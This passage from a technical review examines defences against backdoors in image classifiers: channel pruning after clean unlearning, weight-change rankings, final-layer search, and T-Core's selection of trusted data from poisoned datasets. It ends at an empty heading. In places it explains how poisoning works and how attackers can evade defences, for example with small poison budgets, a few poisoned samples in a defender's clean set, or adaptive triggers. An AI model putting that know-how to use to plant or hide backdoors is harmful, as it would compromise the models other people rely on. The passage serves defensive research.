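The clearest evidence that the backdoor is localised comes from pruning the BadNets network's channels in order of mask value. In the paper, pruning 23 channels left the attack success rate at 81%. Pruning 41, less than 1% of the network's 4,800 channels, reduced it to 0.2%, with clean accuracy still at 92.2%. Fine-Pruning had to remove most of a layer, although on different networks.

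The released log has finer steps and an even steeper drop:

| Mask cut-off | Channels pruned | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0 | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| 0 | 12 | 99.9% | 93.5% |
| 0.10 | 18 | 98.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.15 | 21 | 48.0% | 93.4% |
| 0.20 | 24 | 6.6% | 92.8% |
| 0.30 | 32 | 1.7% | 92.8% |
| 0.60 | 107 | 0.3% | 89.4% |
| 0.70 | 204 | 0.1% | 81.7% |
| 0.90 | 753 | 0.0% | 25.2% |

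Increasing the number of pruned channels from 18 to 24 lowered the attack success rate by 92 percentage points and clean accuracy by 0.6. The backdoor therefore cannot be spread evenly over the network. If thousands of channels each carried a small part of it, removing six more would make almost no difference.

The backdoor may not consist of those six channels, because 18 others had already been pruned and the network may have tolerated the loss of either group alone. Testing this would require pruning the six from an otherwise intact network. Fewer than six channels could also be sufficient, since the log gives results only for groups of channels.

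These channels are spread across layers. At each cut-off, the code prints the next channel to be pruned. The step from 18 to 21 channels included one from the third of the network's four residual blocks, and the step from 21 to 24 included one from the first layer. A first-layer channel could plausibly be involved in this backdoor. The trigger is a 3×3 patch of black and white pixels, and the first layer's filters are also 3×3, so one filter could in principle respond to the entire trigger. That makes BadNets a particularly favourable case. If the trigger were a faint wave across the whole picture, no 3×3 filter could cover it, and a network might need more channels to recognise it.

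The paper and the log also differ on how many channels matter. Pruning 23 left the attack at 81% in one run, while pruning 24 left it at 6.6% in the other. Both runs used BadNets on a ResNet-18, so the exact set of channels seems to depend on the trained network, the choice of clean pictures, or both. In both runs, pruning a few dozen channels out of thousands was enough to suppress the attack.

### One block at a time

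Another experiment by Li and colleagues makes it hard to argue that the backdoor is located in the few dozen channels whose masking stops it. After its first layer, a ResNet-18 arranges its convolutions in four successive residual blocks, with shortcuts that add each unit's input to its output. Li and colleagues restricted the mask to one block at a time, and the attack success rate fell below 10% whichever block they chose.

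So at least four non-overlapping sets of channels can each stop the attack. A small set is enough to disable the backdoor. The mask that covers the whole network selects one such set, and a different procedure could select another and be just as successful.

One simple explanation is that the trigger signal passes through the blocks in sequence. Early channels might detect the patch, later ones might combine this with other features, and the last block might turn the result into evidence for the attacker's class. Cutting the signal at any block would then stop the backdoor. If a block instead contained several independent paths, like the parallel ones described earlier, a defender would have to cut them all, and pruning a few channels should leave some paths working. The BadNets results are therefore evidence against heavy duplication within a block, at least if the mask removed only a small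 part of the block.

The shortcuts make the result more surprising. In the first block, they copy the first layer's output past the convolutions unchanged, and a mask on the block cannot affect that copy. If a first-layer channel has detected the patch, its signal therefore still reaches the second block. Masking only the first block nevertheless stopped the attack. Perhaps the later layers rely on what the first block adds to this signal. Alternatively, the first block may have no channel specific to the trigger, and pruning may disturb the features enough to spoil a finely tuned response in later layers.

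Trigger-activated change could help separate these explanations. Someone who has the trigger could prune the first block's suspect channels and measure how strongly the later blocks still react to the trigger. If the signal passes through the blocks in sequence, the later reactions should mostly disappear. If they persist but no longer lead to the attacker's class, the removed channels were not carrying the signal, and pruning them interfered with how the network uses it.

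The lack of a unique set helps a defender, who has several chances to find one that works. But it also makes the backdoor harder to locate, because even if a set of channels is sufficient to remove it, the rest of the network may still play a part in it.

### Where it breaks down

The method did poorly when the attacker had poisoned only 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. The network in the released log was trained with 5,000 poisoned pictures, or 10%. An attacker who has to slip pictures into someone else's dataset would much rather add 250 than 5,000, so this weakness matters in practice. When a backdoor is learned from so few examples, gradient ascent may raise the loss less easily through it. Unlearning would then ruin accuracy in some other way, and the mask would select other channels.

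It also did poorly on EfficientNet, a family of networks built differently from ResNets. Many of EfficientNet's convolutions process each channel separately, and small extra layers rescale the channels for each image. One mask value per channel may capture less there, though this is only a guess at the cause.

Unlearning for too long also causes problems. The loss has no upper limit, so further ascent keeps distorting the weights after accuracy has reached chance. At some point no setting of the mask can repair the network, and the mask values then provide little information about the original network. The released code includes a line meant to limit the size of the gradients, but it runs before the gradients are computed and has no effect, so the stopping rule is the only real protection against excessive unlearning.

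More surprisingly, extra clean data can do harm. When Li and colleagues enlarged the defence set from 1% to 10% of the training data, clean accuracy collapsed under two of the attacks. This may be because the code's stopping rule checks accuracy only once per pass through the defence set. With 500 pictures, a pass takes four updates, and in the log accuracy fell from 67.0% to 45.4% between one pass and the next. With 5,000 pictures, a pass takes forty updates, so the ascent can run far beyond the intended point before the next check. If this is right, the extra pictures themselves are harmless, and checking more often or taking smaller steps would fix the problem.

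This matters for comparisons because *defense.rnp*, the version in the widely used benchmark BackdoorBench, takes 10% of the clean data by default. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) tested that version and reports clean accuracy near 10% and a 100% success rate for BadNets, as expected if the network assigns every image to the attacker's class. Lin and colleagues used 5% of the data and measured an average attack success rate of 29.28% over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, nearly six times the figure in the original paper. Against SIG, clean accuracy and attack success were the same as without a defence, so the pruning apparently removed nothing of consequence. The attacks and networks were not identical to those in the original paper, but the method clearly depends on its settings.

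The cut-off is one of those settings. In the original BadNets result, a cut-off of 0.7 pruned 41 channels. In the released log, the same cut-off prunes 204 and reduces clean accuracy to 81.7%. The meaning of a mask value of 0.7 varies between runs because it depends on how badly unlearning damaged the network and how long recovery lasted.

In this case, a defender can use clean accuracy to choose the cut-off, but not the attack success rate. BackdoorBench has a setting for how much of the original accuracy to keep, which is 95% by default. In the log, a rule that raises the cut-off as far as this setting allows would stop at 0.60, with 107 channels pruned, clean accuracy of 89.4% and an attack success rate of 0.3%. Any cut-off from 0.20 to 0.60 would have left the attack success rate below 7%, because the backdoor channels come early in the ranking. If they came late, the rule would stop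 before reaching them, and the defender would see high clean accuracy and no sign that the backdoor remained.

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning also requires a classifier and several hundred clean, correctly labelled images. An encoder alone outputs no class probabilities, so the loss that unlearning is meant to raise cannot be computed until a classification head is trained. If the images used to train the head contain the trigger, unlearning and recovery on those images may no longer separate the backdoor from the ordinary task.

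## Ranking neurons by how far unlearning moves them

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning damages a network by clean unlearning, then learns a mask to find the harmful channels. Two methods from 2024 skip the mask. They compare the weights before and after unlearning and suspect the neurons whose weights changed most. Both did well in their inventors' tests. These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' claim that clean unlearning largely preserves the backdoor's channels.

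### Neuron weight change

Lin and colleagues call their method Two-Stage Backdoor Defense. It begins with clean unlearning, which stops when clean accuracy reaches 10%. The defender then gives each channel $k$ a score, the neuron weight change:

$$\mathrm{NWC}_k=\sum_i \left|\hat w_{k,i}-w_{k,i}\right|$$

Here $w_{k,i}$ is the channel's $i$-th weight before unlearning and $\hat w_{k,i}$ is that weight afterwards. If a channel's three weights go from 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, −0.2 and −0.1, its score is 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6.

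Lin and colleagues justify this score with an experiment that uses the trigger. They unlearned clean pictures from a backdoored network and, in a separate run, unlearned triggered pictures from the same network until the attack success rate fell to 10%. Channels that moved far in one run also tended to move far in the other. They show this correlation in the last convolutional layer of a PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the pictures poisoned. The four attacks were BadNets, WaNet, Input-aware (which Li and colleagues call Dynamic) and SSBA (which hides a faint pattern specific to each picture).

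Such a correlation could appear even if no channel specialised in the backdoor. Some channels strongly affect the output whatever the picture shows, so almost any gradient step moves them a lot. Unlearning cats and unlearning ships might also produce correlated changes. Comparing those changes in a clean network would show how much of the correlation is related to a trigger.

Another check by Lin and colleagues is more persuasive. They ranked channels by trigger-activated change and counted how many of the top channels each defence's ranking also picked. Ranking by neuron weight change picked more of them than the rankings from Fine-Pruning, Lipschitz pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, at every proportion of channels they tried. They also replaced average activation with neuron weight change in Fine-Pruning, which reduced the attack success rate further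 on most of the eight attacks, with little effect on clean accuracy.

Lin and colleagues use activations to explain why clean pictures can reveal channels that respond to a trigger. In the last convolutional layer, clean unlearning raised the channels' response to triggered pictures, unlearning triggered pictures lowered it, and neither changed the response to clean pictures much. On this account, clean unlearning strengthens the backdoor channels until they outweigh the signals that identify the picture. But part of the effect may just be scaling. If a channel outputs 0.2 on clean pictures and 1.5 on triggered ones, making its weights 50% larger adds 0.1 to the first and 0.75 to the second.

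The score also depends on a channel's size, because the formula adds up the weight changes without dividing by the number of weights. In this network, a first-layer channel has 27 weights and a last-layer channel has 4,608. If the defender ranks all layers together, channels in late layers have a large advantage, and the defender could easily miss a first-layer channel that detects a small patch.

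### Zeroing weights and fine-tuning

The defender returns to the original network and selects the 15% of channels with the highest scores, then zeroes the 70% of all weights in those channels that changed most. This is much less selective than Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which removed 41 channels, under 1% of the network, for BadNets.

Zeroing individual weights reduces clean accuracy less than removing whole channels. Lin and colleagues increased the number of selected channels until the attack success rate was at most 0.05%. For four attacks, removing whole channels reduced clean accuracy from 91–93% to 70–76%, while zeroing only the most-changed weights left it at 81–83%. Many high-scoring channels must therefore also contribute to the ordinary task.

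The second stage repairs this damage by fine-tuning on clean pictures with an extra penalty:

$$L_{\text{total}}(w)=L(w)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert_2$$

The gradient norm $\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert_2$ measures how steeply the loss changes as the weights change. Lin and colleagues found larger gradient norms in backdoored networks than in clean ones during unlearning, so they penalise large values to keep the backdoor from returning. Computing the penalty's gradient exactly would take a lot of computation, so they approximate it. For each batch, they compute the gradient $g_1$, move the weights a distance of 0.05 along it, compute a second gradient $g_2$ there, and update the original weights using $0.3g_1+0.7g_2$.

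Fine-tuning without the penalty brought back some of the backdoor. For SSBA, the attack success rate rose from 0% after zeroing to 7.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 1.66% with the penalty. The fine-tuning data contained no triggers, so either part of the backdoor had survived the zeroing, or fine-tuning made the network sensitive to the trigger again in some other way.

### How well it works

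Two-Stage Backdoor Defense used 2,500 clean images, or 5% of CIFAR-10's training set, to lower the average attack success rate over eight attacks from 97.29% to 2.18%. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70%. On a VGG19-BN network, the defense lowered the attack success rate to 5.06%, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered it to 0.93% but lost more accuracy. Two-Stage Backdoor Defense, like Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, did less well when only 1% of the training images contained the trigger.

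Fine-tuning accounts for part of the method's success. Used alone, it lowered the attack success rate below 6% for BadNets, Input-aware, SIG and Trojan. It left the rate between 75% and 96% for Blended, SSBA and LF, an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger. The full method reduced all three below 3%, so zeroing clearly helps against these attacks. But its effect depends on how strongly the model is fine-tuned afterwards. When Lin and colleagues cut the fine-tuning learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001, the attack success rate for LF was 37.03% instead of 2.64%. They also report low attack success rates over a wide range of channel proportions, which is convenient for a defender but makes it difficult to infer how many channels the backdoor needs.

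Lin and colleagues gave Reconstructive Neuron Pruning only 250 pictures, 0.5% of the training set, because it defended poorly with the 5% that the other methods received. With those 250 pictures, its average attack success rate was 29.28% and its clean accuracy was 88.99%. Two-Stage Backdoor Defense, using the same pictures, had a lower attack success rate of 2.93% but also a lower clean accuracy of 86.42%. It also fine-tunes the network, which Reconstructive Neuron Pruning does not, so the difference between the two methods can't be attributed to their neuron rankings alone.

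### What independent tests found

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, traced the apparent gain in clean accuracy to a training setting in BackdoorBench, the benchmark that supplied the attacks. BackdoorBench normally lowers the learning rate during training, which improves accuracy. It does not do this for WaNet, Input-aware and one other attack, so those networks finish training with lower accuracy than they could have had. Any defence that fine-tunes them makes up some of the difference.

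To separate this from backdoor removal, Xu and colleagues gave each backdoored network a twin. They trained the twin in the same way but with at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to plant a backdoor, and ran the same defence on both. For Two-Stage Backdoor Defense on WaNet, using the released code, the average clean accuracies were approximately:

| Network | Before | After zeroing | After fine-tuning |
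|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, constant learning rate | 90.0% | 78.0% | 92.9% |
| Twin, constant learning rate | 91.5% | 45.7% | 92.6% |
| Backdoored, falling learning rate | 92.5% | 79.3% | 92.1% |
| Twin, falling learning rate | 94.2% | 60.4% | 91.6% |

With the constant rate, even the twin, which had no backdoor to remove, gained about a point of accuracy. The backdoored network's accuracy dropped slightly with the falling rate. Xu and colleagues also recalculated the original average without WaNet and Input-aware, and found 91.46% before the defence and 91.21% after it. The defence did remove the backdoor from all nine networks in which WaNet had taken hold, but the claim that removal doesn't reduce accuracy fails.

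Reconstructive Neuron Pruning did much worse in the same tests. Xu and colleagues ran it on 60 twins. Of these, 23 stayed within a point of their original accuracy and 11 lost more than 20 points, with a worst loss of 74. On backdoored networks, the average accuracy loss ranged from 35 to 79 points depending on the attack, even though the researchers chose the cut-off using the true attack success rate. They ran BackdoorBench's version, whose default of 10% of the clean data can itself make accuracy collapse. The results are therefore strong evidence against the method as the benchmark ships it, but weaker evidence about how it performs with 500 pictures.

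### Searching the final layer

The other method, ULRL (short for "unlearn and relearn"), looks for large weight changes only in the final linear layer, which turns the network's features into class scores (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024, *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*). In a PreAct-ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, this layer has ten output neurons, one per class, each with 512 weights and a bias.

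The defender unlearns clean pictures across the whole network until accuracy on them drops below 20%, then measures how far each output neuron's weights have moved. To decide which changes are abnormal, Min and colleagues use the median absolute deviation. Suppose the ten changes are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 15. Their median is 3. The distances from it are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 12, and the median of those distances is 1. In the usual form of the test, a value's score is its distance from the median divided by this typical distance, so the last neuron scores 12 and the one before it scores 2. With a cut-off of 3.5, only the last is suspect. (The pseudocode in the paper omits the division, so the exact scaling of its scores is unclear.)

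A cut-off of 3.5 ordinary standard deviations would never flag anything among ten values. The same limit applies to Lipschitz pruning's rule in small layers.

On a network with the Blended backdoor, the test flagged neuron 0, with a score of 23.20, and neuron 6, with 12.43. Class 0 was the attacker's target, so flagging neuron 0 identified the target class. It is less clear why the test flagged neuron 6. Clean unlearning can make the network misclassify most pictures by sending them to class 0, but pictures that belong to class 0 have to go to another class, and class 6 may have been the easiest alternative. Test accuracy fell to 4.18%, which fits this guess, since a network that put everything in class 0 would get 10%.

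The defender next restores the original network, gives the flagged neurons new random weights and sets their biases to zero. Relearning then trains the whole network on the clean pictures with this loss:

$$L(w)+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}\frac{w_i\cdot w_i^{\text{orig}}}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_i^{\text{orig}}\rVert}$$

$S$ is the set of flagged neurons, and $w_i$ and $w_i^{\text{orig}}$ are the current and original weight vectors of neuron $i$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between these vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Minimising it turns each flagged neuron's weights away from their original direction, while the first term maintains accuracy on clean inputs.

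In the Blended example, the attack success rate was still 28.09% after the first three passes of relearning and fell to 0.49% by the eighth. So giving the two output neurons new weights did not immediately stop the attack. The layers below still passed on a signal from the trigger, which the network could use until further training changed this.

This limits the method's usefulness for a downloaded encoder. A user who trains a new classification head already replaces every output neuron, and attacks such as BadEncoder survive that replacement. The search can identify the attacker's chosen class from the final layer, but not which of the encoder's channels carry the trigger.

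With 500 clean pictures, ULRL lowered the average attack success rate over twelve CIFAR-10 attacks from 98.18% to 1.23%. The two 2024 papers tested the older pruning methods with different results:

| Method | Attack success rate, Lin | Clean accuracy, Lin | Attack success rate, Min | Clean accuracy, Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.29% | 91.34% | 98.18% | 90.05% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 36.53% | 91.02% | 13.96% | 85.18% |
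| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 29.28% | 88.99% | 6.60% | 80.44% |
| Two-Stage Backdoor Defense | 2.18% | 91.70% | – | – |
| ULRL | – | – | 1.23% | 90.71% |

In Min and colleagues' tests, both older methods look better at removing backdoors but worse at preserving accuracy. Different attacks and amounts of clean data contribute to this, but we would also expect it if the two groups pruned to different depths. On VGG19-BN, ULRL left an average attack success rate of 12.66%, slightly higher than both older methods did.

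ULRL's gain in average accuracy is also fragile, because it comes from one attack, Blind. On CIFAR-10, Blind had left the network at 83.32% accuracy before any defence, and without that attack the average change is about −0.1 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the Blind network started at 2.04% and gained 54.53 points, which accounts for the whole average improvement.

None of these results can count as evidence that backdoors are localised, because that assumption is built into both the definition and the search. Min and colleagues define a backdoored network as one with a small set of neurons whose activation produces the attacker's class, which excludes a network whose backdoor depends on thousands of channels. The outlier test used in the search, in its usual form, can flag at most four of ten neurons, whatever the network.

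### What clean unlearning changes

Li and colleagues argue that clean unlearning mostly erases the channels that serve the ordinary task. They conclude that a defender who skips recovery should remove the channels that changed least, while one who uses it should remove those that changed most, because recovery repurposes the backdoor channels. Lin and colleagues skip recovery but remove the weights that changed most, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues recommend for that case.

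Li and colleagues also report an experiment on pruning without recovery. Across five attacks, the attack success rate fell to between 0% and 7.52%, but clean accuracy was only 12% to 41%. This doesn't settle the matter, because a network that damaged can have a low attack success rate for many reasons. Li and colleagues also describe pruning the unlearned network, which was already ruined, whereas Lin and colleagues prune the original.

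Some of the disagreement is about what "changed" means. Li and colleagues support their view with feature maps, in which the response to the trigger stays almost the same after unlearning. Neuron weight change measures distance and ignores direction. If a channel's two weights go from 1 and −2 to 2 and −4, its score is 3. The score is also 3 if both weights go to 0. The first channel still responds to the same pattern, but more strongly, while the second no longer responds to anything. A backdoor channel can therefore keep its function and still be among those that moved most. Min and colleagues describe the backdoor neurons as both changing most and becoming more responsive to the trigger.

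This also fits the behaviour of the unlearned network, which revealed the attacker's class in all ten attacks that Li and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the disappearance of the ordinary channels, but strengthening the backdoor channels would have the same effect. The difference in measures resolves the contradiction between the two descriptions, but not between the two pruning rules.

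The layer may also matter. The weight correlation comes from the last convolutional layer, and ULRL examines the layer after it. The clearest feature maps from Li and colleagues come from the second of four residual blocks. Unlearning could strengthen the late channels that connect the trigger to the attacker's class without changing the early channels that detect it. Both groups could then be right about the layers they examined.

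The stopping point is a less likely explanation, since both papers describe stopping at 10% accuracy. But Li and colleagues use a step size of 0.01, a hundred times the 0.0001 that Lin and colleagues use. Large steps can overshoot and move weights that small steps would barely change, so the two procedures may damage the network quite differently by the time they reach 10% accuracy.

Channels that serve both the clean task and the backdoor make the ranking harder to interpret. Clean unlearning should change a shared channel because the clean task uses it, and removing that channel can also weaken the backdoor. A channel that responds only to the trigger may be dormant on clean images and so hardly change. If a network contains both kinds, removing the most-changed channels would stop the backdoor by cutting shared channels, but would also reduce accuracy somewhat. Removing the least-changed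 channels would cut the trigger-only ones, along with many that do nothing.

Xu and colleagues' twins provide an indirect test. Zeroing the most-changed weights lowered clean accuracy by about 12 to 13 points in the backdoored networks and by about 34 to 46 points in their twins. If clean unlearning moved only weights that serve the ordinary task, zeroing them should hurt both about equally. The much smaller drop in the backdoored networks suggests that many of their most-changed weights do something else, presumably serving the backdoor. This favours Lin and colleagues, but only for WaNet, and Xu and colleagues did not design the comparison for this purpose. Unlearning may also work differently in a network that has no backdoor to exploit.

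A decisive experiment would unlearn one backdoored network once, then prune neurons from copies of the original in four orders: most changed first, least changed first, by how much the trigger actually changes their activation, and at random. The researcher would skip fine-tuning and measure both rates after each small round of pruning, first one layer at a time and then across the whole network. Repeating this with both step sizes and on an otherwise identical network that was never poisoned would test the other explanations.

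Lin and colleagues would be right about which channels to remove if pruning the most-changed ones stopped the attack while accuracy was still high, and Li and colleagues would be right if pruning the least-changed ones did. Each order might work in different layers, in which case no single ranking would suit the whole network. If neither order did better than random pruning but pruning by trigger-activated change did, the backdoor would be localised but unlearning would be a poor way to find it.

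## Finding trusted data when the dataset may be poisoned

Recovery keeps the channels that help classify a set of pictures, so its result depends on those pictures. Suppose the set includes a picture of a ship to which an attacker has added the trigger and the label "truck". A channel that carries the trigger signal helps the network produce that label. Weakening the channel raises the loss on this picture, so recovery increases the channel's mask value. With enough such pictures, the defender keeps the channels that recovery should have exposed.

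A few poisoned samples may be enough to undermine a defence that relies on clean data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added a few to the clean data used by five such defences. One of the five, I-BAU, removes a backdoor by fine-tuning the network on pictures that carry a synthetic trigger but correct labels. With 1,000 clean pictures of traffic signs, it lowered the attack success rate from 97.4% to 12.58%, but when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned, the rate fell only to 81.82%. Neural Cleanse, which also reconstructs the trigger, was less sensitive, but 30 poisoned pictures still raised the attack success rate after the defence from 18.83% to 62.67%. A detector of poisoned samples caught 99.95% of them using 100 clean pictures, but only 3.11% after a single poisoned picture got into that set.

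None of these five defences learns a mask over channels, so their results don't show how much poison the recovery step can tolerate. A mask has far fewer values to adjust than a whole network, which might make it more robust, but a defender can hardly rely on that.

### Why a user may have no certified clean data

Model providers usually keep their pre-training data private, and users often get their own pictures from the web or a supplier. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume no certified clean data in *Secure Transfer Learning*, a stricter assumption than usual. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) suggest that defenders could photograph and label a small clean set themselves. This is realistic for cats and trucks, but less realistic for 43 kinds of traffic sign.

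Inspecting the pictures by hand doesn't solve the problem. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 10% of which were poisoned. When the attack changed both the picture and its label, the inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned pictures and rejected 9.13% of the clean ones. At those rates, about 11 of the roughly 830 pictures that passed would be poisoned, or 1.3%, which is more than the 0.8% that crippled I-BAU. When the attack changed only the picture and kept the correct label, the inspectors missed over 86% of the poisoned pictures, barely better than guessing. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and people might do better with larger ones.

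Automatic detectors also work poorly when the user trains only a classification head. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 20% of one CIFAR-10 class with BadNets and tried six detectors. Activation Clustering found the most poisoned pictures, 71.92%, but a head trained on the remaining data still had an attack success rate of 76.02%. Activation Clustering found none of the pictures poisoned with the Blended attack. A network trained from scratch on poisoned data tends to learn features that separate triggered pictures from clean ones, but a frozen encoder can't learn them, and the head can only rearrange the features it receives.

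But recovery needs only a small set of clean samples, so the defender doesn't have to find all the poison. Zeng and colleagues point out that finding such a set is a different problem from ordinary outlier detection. The defender can reject thousands of good pictures, but must not accept even a handful of bad ones. Zhang and colleagues' defence, Trusted Core Bootstrapping (T-Core), starts from the same idea. It selects a very small set of seeds by a strict test, then uses them to find more clean samples.

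### Choosing the seeds

The user first trains a head of three linear layers on the whole untrusted dataset, with the encoder frozen. T-Core then records each picture's representation at the encoder's output and at the outputs of the head's first two layers. Each representation is a list of numbers, so the distance between two pictures' lists at the same point shows how similarly the network represents them.

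For each class and layer, T-Core groups the pictures with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points in dense regions and doesn't require the number of clusters in advance. A picture remains a candidate only if it belongs to the largest cluster of its class at all three layers. This removes small groups, which may consist of triggered pictures.

T-Core then ranks the candidates by how stable their surroundings are. For a picture $x$ with label $k$, it finds the 50 nearest pictures at each layer and counts those that appear in all three lists and also have label $k$:

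$$n(x)=\left|N_x^{1}\cap N_x^{2}\cap N_x^{3}\cap D_k\right|$$

$N_x^{l}$ is the set of nearest neighbours at layer $l$, and $D_k$ is the set of pictures labelled $k$. Take a picture labelled "truck", and use five neighbours instead of 50:

| Layer | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| Encoder output | A, B, C, D, E |
| First head layer | A, B, C, D, F |
| Second head layer | A, B, D, G, H |

Only A, B and D appear at every layer. If A and B are labelled "truck" and D is labelled "ship", the count is 2. The candidates with the highest counts become seeds, up to 1% of the class. On CIFAR-10, that is about 50 pictures per class.

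A triggered cat labelled "truck" should score badly if the encoder is clean. At the encoder's output, its neighbours are probably other cats, most of which are labelled "cat" and so don't count. In the head, which has learned to classify it as a truck, its neighbours may be trucks or other triggered pictures. Few pictures would be on all three neighbour lists and also have the label "truck".

This reasoning is weaker if the encoder carries the same trigger as the dataset. BadEncoder gives triggered pictures nearly identical features, so these pictures, all labelled "truck", could be each other's nearest neighbours at every layer. The ranking would then favour them, and the defence would depend on the clustering step to put them in a separate, smaller group.

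### How clean the seeds are

Zhang and colleagues tested the selection on five datasets with nine attacks, each at five poisoning rates from 10% to 30% of the target class. In 212 of these 225 settings, none of the seeds were poisoned. In 50 of the settings, the encoder and the dataset carried the same trigger, so the clustering step seems to usually work even in that case.

The results were weaker on SVHN. Its photographs of house numbers often show parts of neighbouring digits, so fewer pictures are typical of their class. With the SIG attack at a 20% poisoning rate, six of the roughly 106 seeds for the target class were poisoned. SIG poisons only pictures that really belong to the target class, so a poisoned picture's neighbours are likely to have the right label even in a clean encoder. This may partly explain the poisoned seeds, although the selection found clean seeds under the same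 attack and rate on the other four datasets.

The main competitor was META-SIFT, which Zeng and colleagues designed for the same purpose. It searches for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other, on the theory that training on clean data prepares a model poorly for poisoned data. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, where the whole network was trainable, it often selected only clean samples. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with SIG at a 30% poisoning rate, 48 of the 50 images it selected from the target class were poisoned. Random selection would have included about 15 poisoned images. T-Core's selection was also faster on CIFAR-10, taking 294 seconds to META-SIFT's 489.

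### Growing the subset

Seeds amounting to 1% of the data are too few for the later stages, so T-Core expands them with an altered form of Confusion Training, a detection method from Qi and colleagues. The original method trains a network simultaneously on the poisoned dataset and on clean pictures with random wrong labels, which are redrawn at every step so that the network can't memorise them. The network can no longer classify ordinary pictures but still links the trigger to the attacker's class, so any sample whose given label it still predicts is suspected of being poisoned. Qi and colleagues found at least 96% of the poisoned samples in each of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 when they trained the whole network.

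When Zhang and colleagues trained only the head, Confusion Training found none of the poison from BadNets or Blended, even with 1,000 clean pictures. Many clean pictures still had low losses, so the low end of the ranking contained both clean and poisoned pictures, but the high end was almost entirely clean. T-Core therefore collects the pictures that the network fits worst.

Each round of expansion starts with a randomly initialised head. T-Core trains it on the untrusted data in the ordinary way, then continues with the combined loss

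$$\lambda\, L\big(h(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L\big(h(x'),y^{*}\big)$$

Here $h$ is the encoder and head together, $x$ is an untrusted picture with given label $y$, and $x'$ is a trusted picture with a random wrong label $y^{*}$. The number $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Afterwards, T-Core computes the loss of every remaining untrusted picture under its given label and moves the 5% with the highest losses into the trusted subset.

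Suppose the trusted pictures include trucks. Their wrong labels teach the head not to classify similar pictures as trucks, so an ordinary truck in the untrusted data might get a probability of 2% for its own label, which is a loss of 3.9. A triggered cat labelled "truck" doesn't resemble the trusted trucks, and the untrusted data keeps teaching the head to classify it as a truck. If that label gets a probability of 90%, the cat's loss is 0.1, and it stays near the bottom of the ranking.

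On CIFAR-10, the first round adds 2,475 images to the 500 seeds, and the second adds 2,351, which brings the subset to just over 10% of the dataset. The expansion ranks all classes together, so the subset may not be balanced between them.

### Contamination as the subset grows

Zhang and colleagues counted the poisoned pictures in subsets of different sizes, with 20% of the target class poisoned. These are the worst results among seven attacks:

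| Dataset | 10% of data | 20% of data | 30% of data | 50% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0 of 500 | 3 of 1,000 | 22 of 1,500 | 82 of 2,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 5,000 | 7 of 10,000 | 115 of 15,000 | 387 of 25,000 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1 of 3,920 | 3 of 7,841 | 84 of 11,762 | 145 of 19,604 |
| SVHN | 7 of 7,325 | 22 of 14,651 | 141 of 21,977 | 300 of 36,628 |
| ImageNet-10 | 2 of 1,006 | 7 of 2,012 | 13 of 3,018 | 119 of 5,030 |

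Contamination never exceeds 0.35% when the trusted subset is at most 20% of the dataset, but it rises quickly in larger subsets. Zhang and colleagues write that it stays below 1% even when the subset is half the dataset, but their own counts come to 3.3% for STL-10, 2.4% for ImageNet-10 and 1.5% for CIFAR-10. The STL-10 result is worse than chance, because the "trusted" half included 82 of the dataset's 125 poisoned pictures and a random half would include about 62.

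Some increase is unavoidable, because a larger subset has to include lower-ranked pictures. Early mistakes may also lead to more. Once a few triggered pictures are in the trusted subset, the next round teaches the head wrong labels for them too. This weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's class, raises the loss of other triggered pictures and makes T-Core more likely to select them.

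The size of the subset therefore matters. Zhang and colleagues give the default as 10% of the dataset in the algorithm and implementation details, but as 20% in the discussion of the results. Contamination is low at both sizes. T-Core uses the subset to identify trusted channels in the encoder and to start training the final classifier.

### When the selection can fail

T-Core assumes that poisoned pictures are a minority in every class, not just in the whole dataset. The smallest class in GTSRB has 210 pictures, so an attacker could outnumber them with 211, about half a percent of the dataset. The tests of seed selection don't cover this case, because poisoned pictures never made up more than 30% of the target class.

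Even if poisoned pictures are a minority of the class, they could form the largest cluster when the clean pictures are varied. Suppose a class has 60 clean trucks, 35 facing the camera and 25 standing sideways, and 40 triggered pictures that the network represents very similarly. If DBSCAN separates these three groups, the poisoned group is the largest. If this happened at all three layers, every candidate would be poisoned.

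The method also needs enough images in each class. One percent of an STL-10 class is five images, and one percent of GTSRB's smallest class is two. Zhang and colleagues name scarce data as a key limitation, citing STL-10, where the full defence lowers clean accuracy more than it does on larger datasets.

An attacker who knows how the selection works can design a trigger that defeats it, provided the attacker can make large changes to the pictures. In the strongest such test, 38 of the seeds were poisoned and the attack success rate after the full defence was 92.52%.

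### Typical or informative samples

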